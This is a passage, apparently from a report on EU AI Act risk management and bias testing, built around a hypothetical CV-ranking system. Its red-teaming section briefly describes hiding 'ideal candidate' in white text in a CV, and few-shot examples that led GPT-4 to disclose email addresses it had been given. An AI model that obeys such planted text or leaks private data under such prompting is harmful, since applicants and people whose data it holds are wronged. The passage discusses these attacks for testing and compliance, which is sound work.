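The questions in step 4 quickly reveal hazards that are missing from the FMEA table. The recruiter might reject everyone below rank 100 without opening their CVs, or send out rejections before reading the CVs that have no score. The company might retrain the ranker on hires that the ranker had recommended, which would reinforce its mistakes. A rule to prevent the first hazard could be that the software does not let a recruiter reject an applicant whose CV nobody has opened.

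STPA can miss risks too. It shows that a low rank can be wrong, but not which applicants will be wrongly ranked. The team would find the problem with foreign degrees only if somebody thought to consider them, and the analysis would leave out other employers who use the same ranker unless somebody included them in the diagram.

Comparisons of the two methods rest mostly on expert opinion. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), which covers control rooms for operating ships remotely, rates several methods and finds that some suit technical causes and others suit human ones. It suggests STPA, with extensions, as one way to cover both. This judgement was preliminary and was not based on a count of the hazards each method found.

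STPA is also slow, so engineers have begun to hand much of it to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and question. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. The slots prevent the model from skipping a question, but the model also draws the diagram, and any controller it leaves out gets no slots.

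In another test, the researchers had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 21 safety principles appeared in the result. A strong pair of models recovered 18, and a weaker pair recovered 12. The models' instructions already contained the principles, so the test was easier than finding unknown hazards. The gap between the pairs suggests that better models will find more.

There is little broader evidence. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of this work, notes that researchers have tested many of the tools on only a few examples and have not shown that the results are repeatable or useful to experts. *SAFARI* (2026) introduces a larger benchmark that uses real industrial hazard analyses, because most earlier studies covered single cases or systems. For now, language models seem useful for adding to a team's list of risks, but not as a substitute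 for the team's own search.

### Red teaming

The methods so far are done on paper, whereas in red teaming people try to make the actual system misbehave. A red team for the ranker might hide the words "ideal candidate" in white text on a white page, or submit the same CV twice with one employment gap added. If the score changes sharply, the team has found a hazard that a diagram might never have revealed.

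Whether testing finds a risk depends on how hard the team tries. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, illustrate this with published tests of GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers put email addresses in the model's input and checked whether it would reveal them. It never did when they simply asked, so a tester who stopped there would have recorded no problem. After they showed it one example of such a disclosure, it revealed the addresses in 51% of trials, and after three examples it did so in 84%.

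What a team finds also depends on who is in it. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends adding members of the public, who may try uses that experts would not think of or notice failures in other languages and cultures. This is plausible, but the measurements so far are narrower. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites an experiment in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. A uniform team may therefore see a harmful output and not take it seriously. The experiment did not measure whether mixed teams find more separate hazards.

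### Incident records

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compared the risks that developers foresee with the harms that journalists report. It examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were copies or unfilled templates.

Developers who did describe risks wrote mainly about the model itself. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions of risk but 27% of 869 recorded incidents, and technical failures made up 37% of mentions but 24% of incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud, made up only 4% of mentions but 22% of incidents. The study also examined risks published by researchers, and 17% of those concerned malicious use, which is closer to its share of incidents.

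Most of these developers were sharing general models and had no legal duty to search for risks, so the study doesn't show how well a provider would do under Article 9. It does suggest what engineers focus on when nobody prompts them. In design sessions for *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that draws on earlier model cards and incidents to suggest risks, developers said they usually concentrate on technical documentation and often overlook the part on risks. They found the tool's suggestions inspiring, which gives some support to using checklists.

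Incident records are also incomplete, because they contain only harms that somebody noticed. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but an applicant harmed by the ranker may not know it, because she gets the same email as everyone else who was rejected. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects reports of harm from Reddit comments and warns that the site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Harms to older applicants and people who do not write in English are therefore likely to be missing.

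Even when a report exists, people classify it differently. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the average agreement between human raters, on the same kind of scale as before, was 0.56 for reports about injuries from self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for reports about chatbots.

### Consulting the people affected

Providers can also ask people directly about the risks. For the ranker, they would ask recruiters, parents returning to work, applicants with disabilities and people with foreign degrees. A recruiter could quickly tell the company that nobody reads past the first page of results.

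*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, provides the best recent evidence on how providers search for risks to rights. The agency's researchers interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts, focusing on AI in five EU countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Those working on AI for employment talked mostly about discrimination, and some raised privacy and disability. None of them mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to engage in work, although hiring tools directly affect that right. They also didn't mention freedom of religion or the rights of older people.

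The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before official guidance was available, and interviewees may have known more than they mentioned. One provider of software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects first saw no risk to the right to asylum, but when questioned acknowledged that the software's findings might influence the decision. Providers could already adopt a method that an expert told FRA her or his organisation uses. It has a questionnaire covering 50 rights and first removes those that are irrelevant to the system.

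FRA also spoke to six jobseekers. Most feared that AI would reinforce existing bias, and some worried about their data. Providers had already raised most of these concerns, so this small group offers little evidence that consultation uncovers new hazards. Consultation may work better with people who have used the product in question.

### Why harms to rights are harder to foresee

Discrimination is often harder to spot than a mechanical fault, such as a lift door closing on someone's arm, because there is often no broken part, injury or witness. Each rejection looks normal on its own, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares many applicants and knows which group each belongs to. Engineers also need to know some law, because a difference in treatment may be lawful for one job and unlawful for another. According to FRA, providers can assess the risk to a right, but only courts can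 decide whether someone has violated it.

Risks are also harder to find in advance because the harm can depend on the deployer's choices. Suppose the ranker penalizes career breaks, which moves ten qualified women from around rank 80 to around rank 130. An employer that interviews the top 200 applicants still interviews all ten, while one that interviews the top 100 interviews none of them. An employer that interviews the top 50 would not have interviewed them anyway. The software has the same fault in all three cases, but the harm depends on a cutoff that the employer picks after buying the software.

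Sometimes only the deployer can notice a risk. One interviewee who used software to assess children's reading told FRA that it might underrate pupils who speak another language at home, because they may not know certain words or references. The deployer, who knew the pupils, asked the provider for two simple changes, to adjust the texts and to let schools register those pupils separately.

CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard is meant to include such settings in the search for risks. It has separate steps for the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, the system's risky characteristics, and the hazards and situations that follow from them. In the standard, foreseeable misuse includes deliberate and accidental acts by every relevant type of user, which would cover both the manager with the staff files and the recruiter in a hurry. But a provider that sells to 300 employers still has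 to guess how most of them work. For a general-purpose model, even the list of uses is open-ended, because others can use the model for almost any task.

### "Known and reasonably foreseeable"

Article 9 covers only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable. If a harm arises from a combination of tools that nobody had reason to expect, a provider does not breach the article by failing to predict it.

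Most of the missed risks described above were familiar problems, not surprises of that kind. The hospital teams overlooked omitted doses even though their own trust had recorded them repeatedly. Career breaks, foreign degrees and hurried recruiters are also common. Article 9 doesn't specify who has to know of a risk, and the natural reading is that a hazard in a public taxonomy or incident database counts as known even if nobody at the company has looked there. The word "reasonably" also suggests comparing what a company found with what a competent provider would have found, which gives little protection to a company that barely searched.

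It is much harder to say when a company has searched enough. Two careful teams can produce different lists, so a hazard that one team missed may or may not have been reasonably foreseeable. A provider that used several methods, consulted recruiters and applicants, and kept a record would have a respectable defence, but no court has tested it because the duties do not apply yet. Language models may raise the standard in the meantime, because once a cheap tool can list 183 unsafe actions, a provider will struggle to argue that any of them was unforeseeable.

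## Can testing show how likely a harm is?

Testing can show that a known failure is rarer than some limit if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. This takes few tests for common failures, but often more than developers can run for rare ones. Testing reveals much less about how severe a harm is, and risk depends on severity as well as likelihood.

Article 9 requires providers to test against thresholds they set beforehand, but not all evidence of compliance measures how a system behaves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes tests, which measure that behaviour, from controls, which check that a process or safeguard exists. All seven methods it lists for verifying human oversight are controls. An assessor can confirm that recruiters are able to override the applicant ranker and still not know how often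 they do so when it is wrong.

### What a clean test proves

If the company tests its CV reader on 1,000 CVs and the reader garbles none, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. In the earlier example, the ranker with both readers installed garbles 500 of the 400,000 CVs it receives each year, or 0.125%. At that rate, a test of 1,000 CVs would find no garbled ones about 29% of the time.

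The company can, however, calculate the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test. If the reader garbles each CV with probability p, independently of the others, it garbles none of n CVs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company sets this to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound, and the formula the "rule of three". For 1,000 CVs with no failures, the bound is 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. The rule is accurate enough for more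 than about 30 trials.

The number of trials a provider must run without a failure grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula. A provider needs 59 failure-free trials to show a failure rate below 5%, 598 for 0.5%, 1,497 for 0.2%, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

The company's threshold for garbled CVs was 0.5%, so 598 clean CVs would be enough. But a reader that garbles 0.125% of CVs would fail that test about half the time, because one garbled CV is enough to fail. The company would do better to test 2,000 CVs and allow up to four failures. Passing would also show a rate below 0.5%, and this reader would pass about 89% of the time. The calculation is no longer 3/n, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for losing its simplicity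 once there are failures to count. It also notes that combining several bounds makes the result increasingly pessimistic. If the company tests for forty hazards and each has a bound of 0.3%, the bounds add up to 12%, although it is very unlikely that all forty rates are that high.

For rare and terrible harms, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

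One way to need fewer tests is to concentrate them where failures are likely. If the company tests 3,000 two-column CVs and the reader garbles none, it garbles fewer than 0.1% of such CVs. Since they make up 2% of all CVs, this fault affects fewer than 1 in 50,000 applicants. A random sample would need 150,000 CVs to include as many two-column ones. The result doesn't cover the other 98% of CVs, though, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that choosing poorly where to concentrate tests can make the estimate less certain.

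The company can also use what it already knows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should combine test results with earlier evidence. If the previous version of the reader passed all 2,000 of its tests and little has changed, the company might count those tests too, which would lower the bound from 0.3% to 0.1%. This is sensible after a small repair but much less convincing after the company has retrained the model. The company also decides how much the old evidence counts, and it has an incentive to count too much because it wants to sell the product.

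All these calculations depend on what counts as a separate trial. If the company makes its 1,000 test CVs by changing the names on 50 templates, and the reader's errors depend only on layout, it has run only 50 separate trials and the bound is about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates the minimum confidence an assessor should have when test results may be related in this way. Its examples are nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars.

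### Small groups

A large test can contain very few people from a particular group. Suppose the 1,000 CVs in the clean test came from a typical mix of applicants:

| Group | CVs in the test | 95% upper bound on garbling | Random CVs needed to show a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 0.3% | 598 |
| Women | 400 | 0.75% | 1,495 |
| Applicants with foreign degrees | 80 | 3.7% | 7,475 |
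| Applicants over 60 | 10 | 26% | 59,800 |

The same clean test that shows the reader garbles at most 0.3% of CVs overall cannot rule out that it garbles a quarter of the CVs from people over 60. This could easily happen if older applicants tend to use an older template. To show that the rate for people over 60 is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test about three million random CVs, more than its customers receive in seven years.

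The simpler solution is to seek out 598 CVs from people over 60. That works for one group but is harder for combinations, such as women over 60 with foreign degrees. Many CVs also omit age.

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026), for example, reported in June that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash causing serious or fatal injury. Typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time. Waymo claims statistically significant results in Atlanta only for two outcomes that are more common, crashes with any injury and crashes in which an airbag deployed. Its safety page nevertheless lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for the city.

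### Accuracy and the errors it hides

Garbling is easy to test because anyone can compare the reader's output with the CV. Whether the ranker chose the right people is harder, and the answer depends on which errors the company counts. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 applicants for a vacancy are qualified, and the employer invites the top 100:

| | Invited | Not invited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 72 | 48 | 120 |
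| Not qualified | 28 | 852 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The ranker is right about 924 people, so its accuracy is 92.4%, but software that rejected everybody would be 88% accurate.

Precision, the share of invited applicants who are qualified, is 72% here. Recall, the share of qualified applicants who are invited, is 60%. An employer who wants good interviews cares mostly about precision and may be satisfied with that result. The employer never meets the 48 qualified applicants who lose an interview, and they affect only recall.

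The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the ranker lets through, here 28 out of 880, or 3.2%. For crane operators, letting through an unqualified applicant is the dangerous error. The low rate is misleading because unqualified applicants are so numerous that those let through make up 28% of the people invited.

A company could truthfully report either that its ranker is 92.4% accurate or that it misses 40% of qualified applicants. The Act does not specify which measure to use. Auditors also compare these rates between men and women to look for discrimination, which may not show up in an overall figure.

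A provider can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues simulated software that estimates the age of shoppers buying age-restricted goods. They set the cutoff just above the highest age the software estimated for any minor in the test, so that no minor passed, and then counted the adults who fell below the cutoff and needed a manual check. In a test with 60 minors, the cutoff was 23.4 years and 18% of adults needed a check. With 600 minors, one extreme estimate raised the cutoff to 26.9 years, and 29% of adults needed a check.

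They acknowledge that choosing the cutoff after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is. They also note that the "area under the curve", a popular single score, covers every possible cutoff. The ranker's developer therefore can't use it to find out what happens at rank 100.

### When the test differs from real use

The same software can get different test results depending on the mix of test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the software would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers counted correctly, and either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the cat and dog results to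 match Germany's mix.

Wiesbrock proposes that testers model the environment, including how often each condition occurs, and then draw test cases from the model. He demonstrates this for automatic trains. The ranker's developer could do something similar with CV layouts, languages and career histories, but it would have to know how common each is among its customers' applicants, which will differ between, for example, an employer in Lisbon and one in Helsinki.

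A system can perform worse when it moves to a new place, so checks by outsiders at several sites are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in four cities. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

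Waymo's safety page lists a very different result for Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both results could be correct. The institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, with or without injuries, and its data end in 2024, whereas Waymo's figure covers injury crashes and runs to June 2026. But someone who saw only the four-city average would have had no reason to look at Austin.

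Leakage makes a test too easy because the test data overlap with the training data, so the system has in effect seen some of the answers. People often apply for several jobs with the same CV, and a random split of the ranker's 50,000 past applications would put some of these CVs in both the training and test data. Suppose the ranker is right about 99% of CVs it has seen and 85% of new ones. If 30% of the test CVs are repeats, the company will measure 89.2% accuracy, but its customers will get closer to 85%. The company can avoid most of this error by keeping all of a person's applications in the same set and testing on a later year than it trained on.

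The labels, the answers the tester treats as correct, are a more serious problem for hiring. The company's records show whom employers hired, not who would have done the job well. If past recruiters rejected ten qualified women because of career breaks, the test data label those women as unqualified. A ranker that rejects them again is scored as correct ten times, and repairing it so that it invites them lowers its measured accuracy. More data of the same kind will not help. The company would need labels from another source, such as experts who assess a sample of applications without seeing the original decisions, and those experts may share some of the recruiters' prejudices.

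### Benchmarks

Providers that build on a language model may also rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. A further problem with benchmarks is that they may not measure the abilities they are named after, which psychologists call a lack of construct validity. For example, a test of "communication skills" might mostly reward native speakers of English.

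A large review suggests that this is common. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 language-model benchmarks in detail. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the review that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples, meaning data that were easy to get. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none, and slightly less than half gave no evidence or argument that they measured it. That essay calls many benchmarks "largely useless", which is a stronger claim than these figures support. A benchmark without a published justification may still be sound, but a provider has no good way to tell.

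Public tests also cover some capabilities much more than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of model capabilities drawn from the AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned abilities such as evading human oversight or self-replication. Self-replication is little concern for a ranker, but a more capable system could pass many public tests without its provider learning anything about these dangers.

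Bean and colleagues recommend that developers study models' errors and check whether something other than the intended ability explains them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers to publish their results for each question, which would let outsiders do the same. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that the figures from a faulty benchmark audit don't show the fault, and readers rely on those figures to decide whether to trust the benchmark.

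### How bad is the harm?

The severity of physical injuries is fairly easy to score. American police reports use a scale that includes "incapacitating" and "killed", and Waymo counts a crash as serious if anyone involved falls into either category. People may disagree about borderline injuries, but they agree that death is worse than a broken leg and can usually find out which happened.

Loss of dignity or equal treatment has no such scale. Two women may lose the same interview because of a career break, and one may be barely bothered while the other gives up looking for work. Part of the wrong is that the software treated them as worth less than other applicants, which remains true even if they find better jobs the next day. It is also unclear how to add up such harms. Ten rejections of one person may be worse than one rejection each for ten people, yet both count as ten lost interviews.

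Companies often deal with this by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines a band for probability with a band for severity. A simple one for the ranker might look like this:

| Applicants affected | Minor harm | Serious harm | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | Medium | High | High |
| 0.1% to 1% | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than 0.1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose 0.5% of applicants miss out on an interview because of the career-break problem. The risk is low if the team considers this a minor inconvenience, and high if it considers it a breach of a fundamental right. Further testing would not settle which view is right, because the test result is the same in both cases.

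The bands also discard information from the tests. A fault that affects 0.1% of applicants falls in the same row as one that affects 0.9%, though across 400,000 applications the first harms 400 people and the second 3,600. The row can depend on which number the company enters. In the clean test, the reader garbled none of the ten CVs from people over 60. The risk to this group goes in the bottom row if the company enters the observed rate of zero, but in the top row if it enters the upper bound of 26%.

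A matrix is still useful for sorting a long list of hazards quickly. For harms to rights, it seems better to record the facts that bear on severity: how many people the fault affects, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the victims could discover it and complain. The company can also set a limit on unequal treatment instead of scoring it, and allow no benefit elsewhere to justify exceeding that limit. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) similarly argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that bias depends on context, and that developers need to test for it in realistic scenarios because a single score is not enough.

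### Testing in real conditions

One reply to these problems is that developers should stop relying on laboratory tests and try the system on real cases, starting with a few. Bisconti and Galisai accept that the probability of a hazard is hard to estimate for new models. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest staged release, in which the provider gradually expands use under safeguards and watches for early signs of harm.

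Robotaxis show how much this can achieve. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (55 fewer) than human drivers would have had. A test track could not have supplied that evidence, but gathering it on the road took time. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, describes itself as the first study of driverless cars to reach statistical conclusions about the more serious crashes. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a conclusion about deaths alone.

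The evidence also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the company says its cities get no appreciable snow. The total mileage combines many versions of the software, because splitting it by version would leave too few miles for each. During a staged release, members of the public bear the risk that the developer is trying to measure. Exposing them to that risk is easier to defend when laboratory tests have already ruled out the common failures.

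Staged release works less well for hiring, because the company would have to look deliberately for wrongly rejected applicants. Suppose five employers try the ranker on a total of 20 vacancies, each with 1,000 applicants. For each vacancy, recruiters read 50 CVs chosen at random from the 900 that the ranker placed below the top 100, without seeing the scores. If 53 of the 1,000 CVs they read come from qualified applicants, the company can estimate that about 950 qualified applicants missed an interview because of the ranker, with a plausible range of 700 to 1,200.

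This trial gives much better evidence than a score on past hiring decisions, and it takes only a few days of reading. But it still relies on the recruiters' idea of who is qualified, and the sample would include only about ten people over 60. Employers who volunteer for it are also likely to be more careful than the company's other customers.

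## Can discrimination be measured and removed?

Developers can measure several kinds of discrimination, and they can usually reduce the kind they choose to measure. They generally cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, because groups often differ in the share of their members who are qualified. Some corrections that work in testing fail with a new employer or a new kind of CV.

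### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. The current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and place the system is meant for. A company that trained its applicant ranker on Dutch applications would have to consider whether that data suits an employer in Portugal.

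The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The Act emphasizes cases where a system's output influences its later input, such as when the company retrains the ranker on people the ranker recommended. Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure bias or how large a gap between groups is permitted.

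Representative data would not solve the career-break problem. Even if the company collected a perfect sample of past applications, the ranker would still learn from recruiters who marked down career breaks.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To find out whether the ranker disadvantages a group, the company has to know who belongs to that group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and religion. Sex and age are not among them, so the company can compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but it needs special permission to check for bias against disabled applicants or an ethnic minority.

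That permission was in Article 10(5) until July 2026 and is now in Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation;
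- it controls and documents who has access;
- no other party receives the data;
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- it records why it needed them.

Two of these conditions could make good testing harder. A company that deletes the data after one correction has to collect them again when it retrains the ranker. And if no other party may see the data, an outside auditor will struggle to repeat the analysis.

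The amendment also lets deployers, and providers of other AI systems, use sensitive data to look for bias, and states that this wider permission creates no duty to do so. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says more broadly that the amendment creates no obligation to perform bias detection. Providers of high-risk systems still have that obligation, because the amendment left their duty under Article 10 in place.

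During the legislative negotiations, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing sensitive data to be used only when strictly necessary and within clear limits, as the National Law Review reported. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers. It considered this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The final text addresses the authorities' concern better than EDF's. A company still needs some information about who is disabled to test for bias against disabled applicants, and most CVs don't include it.

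### Three measures of fairness

Suppose the ranker keeps or rejects each applicant, and each applicant is either qualified or unqualified. Three common measures compare two groups, A and B. The vertical bar means "among".

**Demographic parity:** the ranker keeps the same share of each group.

P(kept | A) = P(kept | B)

**Equal error rates:** qualified applicants have the same chance of being kept in both groups, and so do unqualified ones.

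P(kept | qualified, A) = P(kept | qualified, B)

P(kept | unqualified, A) = P(kept | unqualified, B)

**Equal predictive value:** the applicants the ranker keeps are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from.

P(qualified | kept, A) = P(qualified | kept, B)

These measures matter to different people. A qualified applicant cares about the first line of equal error rates, which gives her chance of an interview. A recruiter cares about predictive value, because if it differs between groups, the same result means different things for different applicants. Demographic parity is the easiest to check because it needs no information about who is qualified. That also makes it the easiest to satisfy badly, since a ranker could pass by choosing men carefully and the same proportion of women at random.

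### Why the measures conflict

Simple arithmetic links the second and third measures. Suppose a group has N applicants and a share p of them, called the base rate, is qualified. The ranker then keeps TPR × p × N qualified applicants and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified ones, where TPR is the true positive rate (recall) and FPR is the false positive rate.

If PPV (positive predictive value) stands for precision, the ratio of unqualified to qualified applicants among those kept is

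(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show the conflict. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are equal. If their base rates differ, the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are rankers that never keep an unqualified applicant or never keep a qualified one.

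For example, an employer advertises a job that needs ten years' experience. Half of the applicants over 40 are qualified, but only a fifth of the younger ones are. The ranker has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Over 40 | 40 and under |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 250 | 100 |
| Qualified and kept | 200 | 80 |
| Unqualified and kept | 50 | 80 |
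| Share of the group kept | 50% | 32% |
| Predictive value | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The error rates are equal, but half of the younger applicants on the list are unqualified. To raise the younger group's predictive value to 0.8 without dropping qualified people from the list, the company would have to cut that group's false positive rate to 0.05. An unqualified older applicant would then be four times as likely to make the list as an unqualified younger one. Demographic parity would not help either, because if the ranker kept 250 younger applicants, at least 150 of them would be unqualified.

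A dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, prompted this work. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

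Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a score of 70%, for example, means a 70% chance of being qualified in each group, the average score of qualified people is the same in each group, and so is the average score of unqualified people. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

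### What the theorem does not forbid

When base rates differ between groups, the theorem rules out exactly equal error rates together with exactly equal predictive values. A company can still equalise one of the two, or bring both close to equal, so it can't use the theorem to excuse every gap.

Suppose the second group's base rate were 40% instead of 20%, with the first group's still at 50%. The ranker keeps 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, and it keeps 20% of the unqualified applicants in the first group and 16% in the second. The predictive values are then 80% and 77%, so the error rates and predictive values each differ by at most four points between the groups. Demographic parity still fails, because the ranker keeps 50% of the first group and about 42% of the second.

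*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counts the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are nearly equal across groups. If the measures may differ by up to five points, many combinations work as long as the groups' base rates are less than 20 points apart. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are compatible because five points is a generous allowance.

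Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In data on employment in New York, where the base rates of men and women differed by about four percentage points, they found a fair selection for every shortlist length. In data on a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns, they found none. However, their program used the true outcomes to choose people. It showed that a fair selection can exist, but a developer would still have to build a model that finds one without them.

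The base rate may be wrong. The company's labels come from recruiters who marked down career breaks, so women will seem qualified less often than they are. Part of the apparent conflict then comes from the old discrimination.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can match on every listed criterion and still differ in some other way. A developer therefore has to decide which differences would do the most harm in the particular use. For the ranker, a sensible first choice is the share of qualified applicants in each group who get an interview, since missing an interview is the main harm.

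### Three places to correct bias

A developer can change the data, the training or the decisions that follow from the scores.

**Reweighing the data.** Suppose 30,000 of the company's 50,000 past applications came from men and 20,000 from women. Employers hired 3,000 of the men (10%) and 1,000 of the women (5%), or 8% of all applicants. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, they would have hired 2,400 men and 1,600 women. The company weights each record by the expected number divided by the actual number, so a hired man counts as 0.8 of a record and a hired woman as 1.6. The rejected applicants get weights close to 1. In the weighted data, both sexes have a hiring rate of 8%.

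Weighting the data takes little computation and works with most training methods. But if the recruiters rejected women with career breaks more often than other women, the weighted data still contains that pattern, and the ranker can learn it.

**A constraint during training.** Training normally looks for the model with the fewest errors. The developer can instead have it minimise the errors plus a penalty for the gap between groups:

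error rate + λ × gap

The number λ sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one version of the ranker has an error rate of 8% and a gap of 10 points, and another has 8.5% and 2 points. Training selects the first if λ is zero, but the second if λ is 0.1, because the second then has the lower total (8.7 against 9.0).

**Separate cutoffs afterwards.** The developer can also leave the model alone and use a different cutoff score for each group. Suppose the 120 qualified applicants for the usual vacancy are 72 men and 48 women, 12% of the applicants of each sex. With a single cutoff of 70, the employer invites 48 of the qualified men (67%) and 24 of the qualified women (50%). The developer then raises the men's cutoff to 72 and lowers the women's to 66. The employer still invites 100 people, including 42 of the qualified men and 28 of the qualified women, or 58% of each. Accuracy falls from 92.4%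 to 92.0% because the employer invites two fewer qualified applicants and two more unqualified ones.

The last method is the crudest, and researchers long assumed they could do better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested that assumption by training 11,000 models on six sets of census and health survey data. They applied separate cutoffs to the single most accurate model and compared the results with those of methods that alter the data or the training. At every level of fairness, the cutoffs matched or beat the alternatives. Earlier studies had often compared methods that started from models of different quality or allowed different gaps between groups.

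The tests did not include reweighing, and they used tables of facts such as age and education, so the result may not hold for free text like a CV. Making both error rates exactly equal across groups can also require the software to decide some cases at random, though allowing a small gap can avoid this.

### Treating groups differently

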